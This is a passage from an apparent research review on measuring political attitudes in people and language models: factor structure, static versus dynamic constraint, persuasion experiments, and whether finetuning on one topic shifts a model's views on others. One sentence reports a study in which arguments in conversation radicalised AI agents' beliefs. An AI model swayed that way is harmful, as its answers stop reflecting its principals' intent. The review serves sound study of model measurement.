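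Some features of a scale reflect its maker's choices. Everett named his two factors "social" and "economic" conservatism, although the economic one includes gun ownership, with a loading of 0.64. He also dropped tax and immigration, partly because they correlated less well with the other items and partly because their meaning seemed ambiguous. Dropping such items is normal when building a scale, but a researcher who uses the scale to measure spread will be testing a model on topics chosen because people's views on them correlate, and will not learn whether its views on immigration changed.

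A high reliability figure doesn't show that a scale measures one thing, either. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistent a set of items is, was 0.88 for Everett's whole scale even though he had divided it in two. Alpha rises with the number of items, and 12 items reach 0.88 with an average correlation of only about 0.38.

### Weak correlations and noisy answers

Everett's respondents rated broad phrases, many of them slogans of American conservatism. Questions about specific policies have often produced much weaker correlations. The classic evidence is in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which introduced the term "static constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Converse compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a national sample of the public on seven issues, including federal aid to schools, housing and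 foreign aid.

The association between pairs of domestic issues averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, on a measure that, like a correlation, is zero when two answers are unrelated. For pairs of one domestic and one foreign issue, the averages were 0.25 and 0.11. So, on average, a candidate's view on a domestic issue predicted his view on a foreign issue about as well as an ordinary citizen's view on one domestic issue predicted her view on another. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools also tended to be internationalists (0.35), whereas members of the public who favoured it were slightly less likely to be (−0.17). Converse thought the public's answers were so loosely organised that factor analysis would be pointless.

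The low figures could partly reflect noise. People misread questions or choose between adjacent options almost at random, and this weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variance that is not random error. Suppose attitudes to the economy and to crime truly correlate at 0.6, but a single question on either has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation between one question on each subject will be 0.24. If a researcher asks ten such questions on each subject and averages them, the reliability of each average is 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87, and the observed correlation rises to 0.52.

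Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) applied this reasoning to American surveys. They averaged answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that people's preferences were considerably more stable and better organised than single questions had suggested. This weakens Converse's conclusion but does not remove the difference between politicians and the public. Coppock and Green, in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, cite a 2019 estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold opinions constrained in the static sense.

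Averaging answers has limits, for language models as well as people. It removes errors that are independent from one question to the next, but a habit of agreeing affects every question and remains in the average. Averaging can also make people with strong views look moderate. Hare and colleagues give the example of two people answering two questions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. One answers 1 and 7, and the other answers 7 and 1. Both average 4, although they disagree as strongly as possible on both questions. Similarly, a finetune that makes a model much more conservative on taxes and much more liberal on prisons could leave its average unchanged.

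### One political dimension or two

A single left-right dimension describes American politicians well, and Hare and colleagues note that adding more dimensions does little to explain the positions members of Congress take. Ordinary people's beliefs are multidimensional even though political rhetoric follows one dimension, according to the political scientists Treier and Hillygus, whom Everett quotes. They argued that some self-described moderates are conservative on one dimension and liberal on the other. Libertarians, for example, are typically somewhat liberal on social issues but conservative on economic ones, according to the psychology magazine In-Mind.

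Feldman and Johnston (2014) analysed nationally representative American data in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*. They argued that people hold abstract beliefs that organise their policy preferences within a domain such as economics, but don't necessarily connect those beliefs to the ones that organise another domain.

Hare and colleagues found that two or three dimensions were enough to map disagreement among respondents in three American surveys, which contained 80, 12 and 58 policy questions. They measured how much each pair of respondents disagreed across all the questions, then placed them on a map so that people who disagreed more were further apart. The maps fitted the real answers better than shuffled answers. The first dimension separated Democratic from Republican voters, and the second added little to predictions of how people voted.

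The link between domains also depended on political knowledge. In the 2012 survey, people who scored higher on moral traditionalism tended to believe less in economic equality. This correlation had a magnitude of 0.14 among the least knowledgeable respondents, 0.32 in the middle group and 0.60 among the most knowledgeable. A researcher would therefore have good reason to use one dimension for a sample of well-informed Americans, but not for a sample of the least informed.

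Outside the United States, the two dimensions often do not align. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, analysed World Values Survey answers collected from 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They paired each of three measures of cultural attitudes (sexual morality, immigration and women's role at work) with each of two measures of economic attitudes (social welfare and the ownership of business), giving six pairs. If left and right meant the same thing everywhere, people with right-wing cultural views would tend to have right-wing economic views too.

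The average correlation within nations was slightly negative for all six pairs, ranging from −0.013 to −0.058. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7 to 21 per cent of nations and significantly negative in 34 to 58 per cent. Malka and colleagues suggest that many people's views range from favouring protection to favouring freedom, so someone who wants security may favour both traditional norms and a generous welfare state. This pattern was more common in post-communist and less developed countries and among people who took little interest in politics.

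Random error weakens a correlation but does not reverse its sign, so it does not explain the negative correlations. The true relationships could be stronger than the measured ones, though probably not very strong. The two questions in the welfare measure correlated at only 0.22 on average, and the two in the sexual morality measure at 0.41. Correcting for this error would change the average correlation between the two measures from −0.027 to about −0.06.

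Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2020), in *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, report that people's views on different policies correlate in very similar ways throughout the Western world. They attribute this partly to differences in moral universalism, meaning how far people are as altruistic and trusting towards socially distant people as towards those close to them. This finding is compatible with that of Malka and colleagues because it concerns Western countries, where politicians and the media have often presented cultural and economic positions as a package, while most of the nations Malka and colleagues studied are not Western. A left-right factor estimated from American respondents is thus a reasonable starting point for studying a model's answers to American political questions, but it is poor grounds for assuming that "right-wing" training will mean the same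 thing across countries.

### Moral foundations and the circle of values

The number of factors is also unsettled for moral questionnaires. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists proposed in Moral Foundations Theory that moral judgements draw on several distinct intuitive concerns. The original questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Atari and colleagues (2023) revised it, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions).

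The split between equality and proportionality would matter for a model finetuned on pro-market economics. If its endorsement of proportionality rose by 0.5 and its endorsement of equality fell by 0.5, a fairness score averaging the two would not change.

Researchers also disagree about whether the answers support all these separate factors or only two broad ones, one combining care and fairness and the other combining the three "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Both descriptions can be useful if the binding foundations are distinct but strongly correlated. Similarly, patriotism and the military formed the small additional factor that Everett rejected, and in the two-factor solution they joined religion and traditional values under social conservatism.

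Moral and political questionnaires also overlap. In *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism is stronger in WEIRD societies*, Yilmaz and Alper reanalysed data from 7,263 people in 30 societies and used the binding foundations as their measure of social conservatism. If finetuning shifts a model's scores on both a binding-foundations scale and a social conservatism scale, the two shifts may be one change measured twice rather than evidence that the training spread from politics to morality.

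Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges ten values, including security, tradition, stimulation and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who prioritise security and tradition tend to give lower priority to stimulation and self-direction. A circle requires two factors, and a value's loadings on them are the cosine and sine of its angle. If training pushes a model towards one point on the circle, the expected change in each value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that value and the point. Values near the point should rise, those a quarter of the way round should not change, and those opposite should fall. A study that measured only the values expected to rise would miss the falls.

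Part of the trade-off can come from the scoring. Malka and colleagues used a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire and, as is common, subtracted each person's average rating from their ratings of individual values. This removes a general tendency to call everything important, which makes it attractive for language models too. But the ten adjusted scores must add up to zero. If training raises a model's rating of tradition by one point and changes nothing else, the adjusted score for tradition rises by 0.9 and the other nine each fall by 0.1. Ten unrelated ratings with equal variances will correlate at −0.11 with one another after the adjustment. Researchers should therefore also check the raw ratings before concluding that one value displaced another.

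### One set of shifts scored in two ways

The number of factors can change a conclusion about spread, as in the six-statement questionnaire. Suppose that Profits, Rents and Environment belong to an economic factor, and Sentences and Rehabilitation to a social one, with the same loadings as before. Finetuning on pro-market economics then moves the model 0.8 units to the right on the economic factor and does not change its position on the social factor.

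| Statement | Factor | Loading | Actual change | Change implied by one-factor scoring | Change implied by two-factor scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits (target) | Economic | +1.1 | +0.88 | +0.66 | +0.88 |
| Rents (target) | Economic | +0.9 | +0.72 | +0.54 | +0.72 |
| Environment | Economic | +0.4 | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Sentences | Social | +0.6 | 0 | +0.36 | 0 |
| Rehabilitation | Social | −0.6 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
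| Puzzles | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who assumes one factor can estimate the shift by multiplying each change by its loading, adding the products and dividing by the sum of the squared loadings. The result is 1.744/2.90, or 0.60 units to the right. Anyone who read only that number would infer a broad ideological shift and expect the model to favour longer prison sentences. With two factors, the same answers give an economic shift of 0.8 and a social shift of zero. The effect of the training spread beyond its target topics to the environment, but stayed within the economic factor.

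The one-factor estimate depends heavily on the target statements. Without them it falls to 0.15, all of which comes from the statement on the environment. Hare and colleagues point out that environmental policy involves both economic and cultural concerns, so this statement is hard to classify. If the researcher had assigned it to the social factor instead, the social shift would have been 0.15 and the spread would again have seemed to cross domains. Fixing the factors in advance, with data from outside the experiment, prevents researchers from choosing the assignment that gives the most striking result.

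VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's distinction implies that a one-factor score that describes people well may still describe a finetuned model poorly. Training can give the model a combination of views that few survey respondents hold, such as very conservative views on taxes with unchanged views on prisons.

### Correlations between people and links within one person

Survey correlations describe differences between people, whereas finetuning changes a single model, much as an argument changes one person's mind. Suppose a sample is split evenly between two parties. Supporters of one party average 2 on a statement about taxes and 2 on one about prisons, and supporters of the other average 4 on both. Within each party, the two answers vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Across the whole sample, the correlation is 0.5, enough to suggest a common factor. That factor is party membership,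 and no one's attitude to taxes influences their attitude to prisons, so persuading one person to want lower taxes would give no reason to expect their opinion on prisons to change.

Converse thought that much of the organisation in political attitudes arose socially. A small number of people combine ideas into a system, and others adopt the ideas as a package, often knowing which ideas go together but not why. The packages need not be logical. The Shakers, an American religious sect, practised plain dress, celibacy and communal property, but were also enthusiastic about technology and built an early washing machine. This surprised visitors who knew the Amish and expected a sect that had withdrawn from the world to dislike machines. Attitudes may also lack the logical links an outsider would expect. Converse reports that Americans who wanted more government welfare services tended to be keener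 than others on cutting taxes.

A lack of correlation across people can be equally misleading. If security-minded people in one half of a population pair traditional morals with free markets, and those in the other half pair them with a welfare state, the two relationships can cancel out, leaving an overall correlation close to zero even though each group's attitudes are well organised.

Experiments are therefore needed to answer the separate question of whether changing one attitude changes others, which Converse called dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green found that even people whose opinions go together at a given time (static constraint) often change one opinion without changing the rest.

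Correlations between people may nevertheless be more relevant to a language model than to any one person. If a model infers an ideological identity from its training answers, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat suspect, it presumably learned which opinions go together from the text of many writers. People who write about politics are probably more engaged than the average survey respondent, so the correlations in a model's training text may be stronger than those in surveys of the general public, and closer to those Converse found among candidates for Congress.

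## Persuasion experiments on people: whether changing one attitude changes others

Attitudes show dynamic constraint if changing one causes related ones to change too. A single survey can measure static constraint, but to detect dynamic constraint a researcher has to change one attitude, for example with a persuasive message, and then measure the others. Finetuning experiments have the same structure, with a dataset in place of the message.

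Coppock and Green set three requirements for the initial change. It must be genuine, not a sampling fluke, and large enough for any knock-on effects to be visible. Its cause must also be specific to one subject, because otherwise the cause could have changed the other attitudes directly. Political upheavals, which earlier studies relied on, tend to fail this last requirement. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, could have changed Americans' opinions on defence and immigration without either opinion influencing the other.

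### A causal graph with 32 versions

Coppock and Green use four variables to describe the problem. Z is a piece of information that bears directly on issue A but not on issue B. Y_A and Y_B are a person's attitudes on the two issues, as measured by survey questions. I is the person's unobserved belief system, which could be a full ideology or something narrower, such as concern for small business owners.

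Six causal arrows are possible. The information Z can affect the belief system I and both attitudes, Y_A and Y_B; I can affect both attitudes; and Y_A can affect Y_B. Coppock and Green assume that a belief system affects both attitudes or neither, since one that affected only a single attitude would hardly be a system. That leaves five independent choices, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible graphs. By their definition, attitudes are dynamically constrained only if the information affects them through I.

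Their *Supplementary Materials* (2020) sort the graphs by the result each would produce. If the information changes Y_A but not Y_B, only three graphs are possible, and the effect doesn't pass through I in any of them. If it changes both attitudes, 17 graphs are possible, and only eight of them include a path through I. In the other nine, the information affects Y_B directly, or it changes Y_A, which then changes Y_B without any belief system in between. An experiment is therefore easier to interpret when the second attitude doesn't change.

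The pure trait account is one of the eight. In its graph, Z affects I, I affects both attitudes, and there are no other arrows.

### Four op-eds and three samples

In their main experiment, Coppock and Green randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. Each piece took a libertarian position on one subject: funding for the passenger railway Amtrak, a flat income tax, health care for veterans, or Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. The pieces shared a theme of wasteful and meddling government, which readers could easily have applied to the other subjects.

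The experiment used three samples. Two came from the general public, through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and the survey supplier Lucid. The third consisted of "elites", mainly congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. In this third sample, 97 per cent read the news at least daily.

| | MTurk | Elites | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,001 | 2,181 | 2,524 |
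| Average correlation, questions on the same subject | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation, questions on different subjects | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Average effect on the op-ed's own subject | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.245 |
| Average effect on other subjects | 0.004 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Spillover ratio | 0.8% | 6.4% | −9.4% |
| 95% interval for the ratio | −8% to 9% | −26% to 26% | −24% to 5% |

The op-eds changed opinions on their own subjects, with 39 of 48 effects statistically significant. On other subjects, only nine of 144 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Slow adjustment doesn't explain the difference, because when Coppock and Green questioned the MTurk respondents again a month later, the effects on the op-eds' own subjects were still significant and those on other subjects were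 still close to zero.

The effects in the table are in standard deviations. The pooled spillover ratio for the three samples is −1.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −8 to 6. This means that for every 10 points an op-ed moved opinion on its own subject, opinion on the other subjects moved 0.17 points the opposite way, which is well within the margin of error. *Errata*, a list of nine corrections to the article, replaces the printed figure of 1.4 per cent with −1.7 per cent.

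These ratios are surprisingly low only if a common trait would predict higher ones. If attitudes changed together as closely as they vary together across people, the expected ratio would be 56 per cent for the elites, 20 per cent for MTurk and zero for Lucid. These figures come from dividing the correlation between answers on different subjects by the correlation between answers on the same subject, which roughly corrects for the noise in single questions. The intervals for the observed ratios end well below these figures for the elites and MTurk. The Lucid result is no evidence against a trait, because answers on different subjects were uncorrelated in that sample. The elites provide the most demanding test but the least precise estimate, and a spillover of up to a quarter of the direct effect remains possible for them.

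### Closer pairs of attitudes

Attitudes toward Amtrak and Wall Street may be too loosely related for a fair test, so Coppock and Green also tried more closely related questions. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", and these respondents' agreement was 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their answers to four later questions, on same-sex marriage and school prayer, did not shift to match, although all these answers correlated at 0.3 to 0.7. In a replication with nearly 3,000 people, the only significant change on the later questions was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

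This evidence is weaker than the op-ed results because the added words changed which employers the question was about. People may have answered a different question without changing their minds.

The closest pair of attitudes came from a 2018 experiment by Trump and White, which Coppock and Green reanalysed and repeated. Participants saw a graph of American income inequality whose vertical axis either ran from 0 to 100, which made the increase look slight, or was zoomed in, which made it look dramatic. The zoomed version raised the share who believed that inequality had increased dramatically by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the replication. This belief should make people less inclined to call the economic system fair. Scores on a scale of such views fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither fall was statistically significant.

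Coppock and Green take this as further evidence that dynamic constraint is rare, but the estimates are compatible with a modest spillover. Both falls were in the predicted direction, and the target belief changed by about half a standard deviation, so the two spillover ratios are roughly 34 and 15 per cent, with wide margins of error. An additional experiment in the supplement also suggests some spillover. Asking about "welfare" instead of "aid to the poor" made people less supportive of spending, and afterwards they were slightly less supportive of the government reducing income differences. The effect on that second question was not significant in either sample, but the precision-weighted average across the two was a significant fall of 0.15 points (standard error 0.06). Support for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, hardly changed.

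The experiment might also miss the people who have dynamic constraint. An op-ed on tax might persuade mostly people whose opinion on tax is unconnected to their other opinions, while those with tightly linked opinions resist it. Coppock and Green accept that this is possible, but they consider the inequality graph a partial answer because it changed so many people's beliefs.

### Predicting which attitudes will follow

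An average over all non-target attitudes can hide changes in a few of them. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, therefore predicted which attitudes would change. In two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, they first measured participants' attitudes and used the answers to estimate a network in which related attitudes are close together. In a second wave, they tried to change attitudes to terrorism or banking in the first experiment, and to crime or banking in the second. They did not try to change the control group's attitudes.

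The target attitudes changed, and so did some others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more. In a Niskanen Center podcast, Brandt cautioned that these secondary changes were not big. The results are compatible with the near-zero ratios for the op-eds if spillover is small and fades quickly with distance in the network.

They also fit the theory in Brandt and Sleegers (2021), *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, which applies the network model to political beliefs. A single trait could produce the same gradient after any one message, but it could not make attitudes move in a different order after each message. Each experiment has two targets, so the orders can be compared.

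Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also report that changes in the target attitude generally mediated the changes in the others. This finding is less secure because they randomised the messages but not how far each person's target attitude moved. Someone unusually open to persuasion might change several attitudes at once.

Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, tested whether people fail to adjust related beliefs because they don't think of the connection. In the underlying model, a person holds a focal belief ρᵢ and a peripheral belief ρⱼ, and brings the second into line with the first only if

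λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck

The left side is the discomfort of inconsistency, which increases with the gap between the beliefs. On the right, k is the effort of searching memory for related beliefs, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when someone points out the connection. For example, with λ = 1, a gap of 0.3 and k = 0.2, the discomfort is 0.09 and the effort without a cue (c = 1) is 0.2, so the peripheral belief doesn't change. A cue that lowers c to 0.25 reduces the effort to 0.05, which is less than the discomfort, so the person adjusts the belief.

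The preregistered experiment assigned 2,414 Americans to five groups. One was a control, one saw information about income inequality, one saw information about social mobility, and two saw the same information followed by a sentence linking the two issues. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* reports that beliefs about the target issue changed substantially, but beliefs about the other issue did not, even with the linking sentence. The spillover estimates with that sentence were in the expected direction but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A later preprint, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, concludes that belief updating may be largely domain-specific. Keskintürk also remarks that most researchers who look for dynamic constraint don't publish their results, and that these unpublished results are usually mixed or negative, so the published record may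 overstate how often it occurs.

More thought may strengthen the connection between attitudes. In *Extended Persuasion*, Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) asked 213 students to list good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet, then measured their attitudes to the diet and to overweight people. The two attitudes were related only among students who had listed many points. However, whether students were asked for good or bad points had no significant effect on their attitudes to overweight people, so the link could reflect existing differences between the students. A second experiment, on coffee and chocolate, varied how much people could think by giving them a short or long number to memorise, and found more indirect change among those given the short number.

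Coppock and Green cite one exception to the general pattern, a field experiment by Broockman and Kalla, who reported in 2016 that doorstep conversations about transgender rights also affected opinions on gay rights. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time they were judged for being different. That memory is as relevant to gay people as to transgender people, so the conversation could have changed both attitudes directly.

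### Correlated attitudes that move separately

The elites in the op-ed experiment held noticeably correlated opinions but changed them one at a time. This counts against a simple trait reading, in which whatever produces the correlations should also make a change in one attitude spread to others. Attitudes can also change together without being correlated across people. If a message raised everyone's support for two unrelated policies by one point, support for one would still be uncorrelated with support for the other.

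Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, point out that a single survey mixes differences between people with changes within each person. They separated the two using surveys that followed the same people over time. Brandt said in an interview that the correlations between attitudes in a single survey closely resemble the correlations between people's attitudes averaged over ten years. These single-survey correlations therefore mostly reflect stable divisions in society.

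Coppock and Green argue that standard psychometric tools cannot measure dynamic constraint. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of a trait such as conservatism, but doesn't show what would happen if one answer changed. Brandt asked people how likely someone who supports higher taxes, for example, is to support abortion rights. People tend to hold more similar positions on issues they see as connected, but this doesn't show whether changing one position would change another either.

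People may still have a general political trait. One of the three graphs that fit the op-ed results includes a belief system that shapes both attitudes. In that graph, the op-ed changes the target attitude without changing the belief system, which means, in the factor model's notation, that it changes the δs of the target questions but not θ.

If elites' attitudes don't adjust to one another, something else must make them consistent, and Coppock and Green suspect social pressure. Politicians constantly face criticism for contradicting themselves. Coppock and Green found people who favoured smaller government but also wanted more spending on education, and pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them. On a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything), this half's average answer for five other areas of spending was 0.17 lower than the other half's in one sample and 0.15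 lower in another. However, pointing out the contradiction also reminded people of their general view of government, which bears directly on all five areas.

### Finetuning as an outside change

Finetuning meets two of Coppock and Green's three requirements better than an op-ed does. Researchers decide what the training data contain, and they can compare the trained model with an exact copy that was not finetuned, which is impossible with a person. They can also train until the target attitude has changed a lot.

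The remaining requirement, a cause specific to one topic, is much harder to meet. An op-ed about Amtrak is unlikely to affect a reader's opinion of the tax system unless the reader connects the two. Finetuning, however, adjusts weights that the model uses for every answer, so it can change answers on taxes, prisons and jigsaw puzzles without any of these attitudes influencing another. The content of the training data can also bear on other topics. For example, an economics answer that praises private provision over public provision also partly supports private prisons.

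So when a pro-market finetune also shifts answers on criminal justice, all 17 graphs in which both attitudes move are still possible. Testing more topics does not narrow them down, since the training may act directly on each new topic. The same difficulty applies to persuading a model in conversation. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), strengthening one belief shifted a related belief and left an unimportant one comparatively stable, but the arguments for the first belief may have directly supported the related one too.

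Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by using a better control, a second copy of the model trained on the same questions, in the same style, but with the opposite answers. If both copies have become more likely to agree with any statement, subtracting one copy's answers from the other's removes that effect. The difference still includes any effect the arguments themselves had on the model's answers about other topics.

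Training data without political arguments would reduce that problem. The finetunes on support for regional sports teams come close, because liking a team is not a reason to favour any policy. If such a model's politics shift in a consistent direction, the change probably depends on an association the model had already learned, for instance between regions and how people there vote. Even then, the association could connect the team to a general political position or to each opinion separately.

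The near-zero ratios in people can't be used to predict the ratios in models. Someone who reads one op-ed has a lifetime of other experience that keeps their other opinions stable, while finetuning can repeat the same slant hundreds of times and change the model until its answers match that slant.

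## Questionnaires given to many models: whether the answers form factors

People's correlated attitudes often don't change together, but a language model's attitudes might still depend on a common trait. The obvious way to look for such a trait is to factor-analyse models' answers. Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ, but it is unclear what counts as one respondent with language models.

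### What counts as a respondent

Researchers have used three kinds of respondents: different models, one model playing different personas, and repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. A factor describes whatever makes the respondents differ, so its meaning depends on which kind was used.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What correlated answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model, each item in a fresh conversation | Random sampling | Almost nothing, since no answer can affect another |
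| Runs of one model, all items in one conversation | Random sampling, then the influence of earlier answers | How answers within a conversation depend on each other |
| Personas played by one model | The descriptions in the prompt | What the model associates with the people described |
| Different models | Training data, company policies, capability | Which answers vary together across the industry |

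Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary slightly or a population, with each run drawing one member. If it is one individual, 400 runs are like one person filling in a questionnaire 400 times, which shows how much that person's answers vary but not how people differ.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose 25 models each answer 30 times. If an analyst counts the 750 runs as respondents, the standard error of a correlation whose true value is zero is about 0.04, and an observed correlation of 0.15 looks statistically significant. With 25 respondents, the standard error is about 0.20, and the same correlation could easily arise by chance. *A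 validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only.

Runs of the same model can be very alike. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English, and could identify which model had produced the answers. When such data are pooled, each model's runs form a tight cluster, so most of the correlation comes from differences between the nine models, no matter how many times each is run. The nine models are not fully independent either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models share much of their training text and that some learn from the output of older models.

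The problem also affects studies of political finetuning. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to lean left and to lean right, and kept an unaltered copy of each. They gave all six models 105 statements. To meet a rule of thumb of at least five respondents per item, they had each model answer every statement 105 times, then fitted item response models to the 630 sets of answers.

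The study included only six models, and the researchers had made four of them differ on purpose. They also based the training data and the statements on Everett's social and economic dimensions. A latent variable fitted to these answers will therefore largely describe the contrast between the left and right training sets. A statement will appear to measure ideology well if the two sets pushed its answer in opposite directions, even if nothing inside the model links it to the other statements. The study is more informative about refusals, which Wachter and colleagues modelled separately. The unaltered models often avoided taking a position, and a forced agree-or-disagree scale could have recorded this as a political leaning.

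### Attempts to recover human factors

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treated each of three GPT models as a population of respondents. It collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each model and compared them with those of 365 British adults. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six personality traits with ten items each. The other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

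GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-traits questionnaire shared too little variance to justify factor analysis. For the HEXACO-60, the researchers specified in advance which items belonged to which trait and tested how well this structure reproduced the correlations between items. The structure fitted even the human data only moderately, with a comparative fit index of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a common minimum. The GPT-3.5 analysis produced impossible correlations, above 1, between factors, and the GPT-4 analysis did not reach a solution.

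When the researchers let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Response bias could produce this pattern. If some runs tend to agree more than others, then once the reverse-keyed answers are flipped, those runs score high on the forward-keyed items of every trait and low on the reverse-keyed ones. The items then group by keying instead of content. This would fit Meyer and colleagues' conclusion that models' apparent psychological profiles are largely a measurement artefact.

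Average scores would have hidden much of this. Among the people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker, at about −0.23, but also negative, so a researcher who looked only at scale scores might have thought the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's correlations were positive, at about +0.41.

Sühr and colleagues created more variation by adding personas, such as someone who loves to hike. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using a 60-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits. No model's answers formed the five separate groups of items that people's answers form. Without personas or a preset first answer, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random.

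Other results are less negative. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analysed five models' answers to a questionnaire about learning with five theoretical factors. The analysis suggested four factors for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. Claude's five differed from the theoretical five because items from three of those merged into one. Reverse-keyed items did load in the opposite direction from the others, as they should.

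Failing to find factors in repeated runs of a model is weak evidence against a trait. If ten thermometers are in a room at a constant temperature, their readings vary only through measurement error, so they are uncorrelated even though all ten measure temperature. Likewise, a political position that is the same in every run cannot make the model's answers correlate, but finetuning could still change that position and shift all the answers at once.

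Finding the expected factors is not conclusive either, because item wording alone can sometimes produce them. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a method that needs no respondents. It converts each item into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and factor-analyses the similarities between embeddings as if they were correlations. For one clinical scale, an earlier study of this kind found the same factors that people's answers produce. In one early study, however, item meaning predicted almost nothing about responses to a five-factor personality inventory. Where the method does reproduce the human factors, a model that merely gave similar answers to similarly worded statements would appear to have the human traits.

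### An audit of 37 models as survey respondents

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested personas more thoroughly. It gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including their age, role and education, and asked the models to answer four workplace questionnaires as those people. It then compared the factors in each model's answers with the factors in the answers of the full human sample of 263.

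The measure of similarity was Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a factor's loadings are aⱼ in one group and bⱼ in the other, the coefficient is

φ = Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

The coefficient φ equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional, but it can also be high when they are barely related. For example, suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in a model. A different item loads most strongly in each, yet φ is 0.98 because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Researchers also usually pair the factors that match best, which raises φ further.

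The audit therefore shuffled the item labels in each model's solution 500 times and recalculated φ to see what chance would produce.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

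On work performance, the analysis reached no valid solution for the seven models that failed. On work engagement, ten models had factors no closer to the human ones than shuffled factors could be. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of 0.856, which is above the 0.85 that the audit treats as the conventional threshold for an identical structure, so random solutions can pass that threshold. The model would have failed the 0.95 threshold that other researchers require, but with either threshold, φ is hard to interpret without the shuffled comparison.

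Subscales also overlapped more in the models' answers than in people's. A standard test compares the correlations between two subscales with those within each. By this test, 67 per cent of subscale pairs were too alike to count as separate in the models' answers, compared with 33 per cent in the human data. On all four questionnaires, a general factor explained more of the shared variance in the models' answers than in people's. Loadings estimated from personas would therefore probably exaggerate how much attitudes have in common, and a forecast of spread based on them would be too high.

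The personas preserved some real relationships. Changing a persona's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and non-managers. But on the audit's overall measure of similarity to people, the best of the 37 models scored 0.81, while a statistical generator without a language model, fitted to the answers of 163 other employees, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

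### Sexism, racism and morality scales

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* treats each model as one individual. It leaves out factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a suitable sample of models. Instead, it checks whether 17 models give consistent answers to scales of sexism, racism and morality, and whether the scores predict anything.

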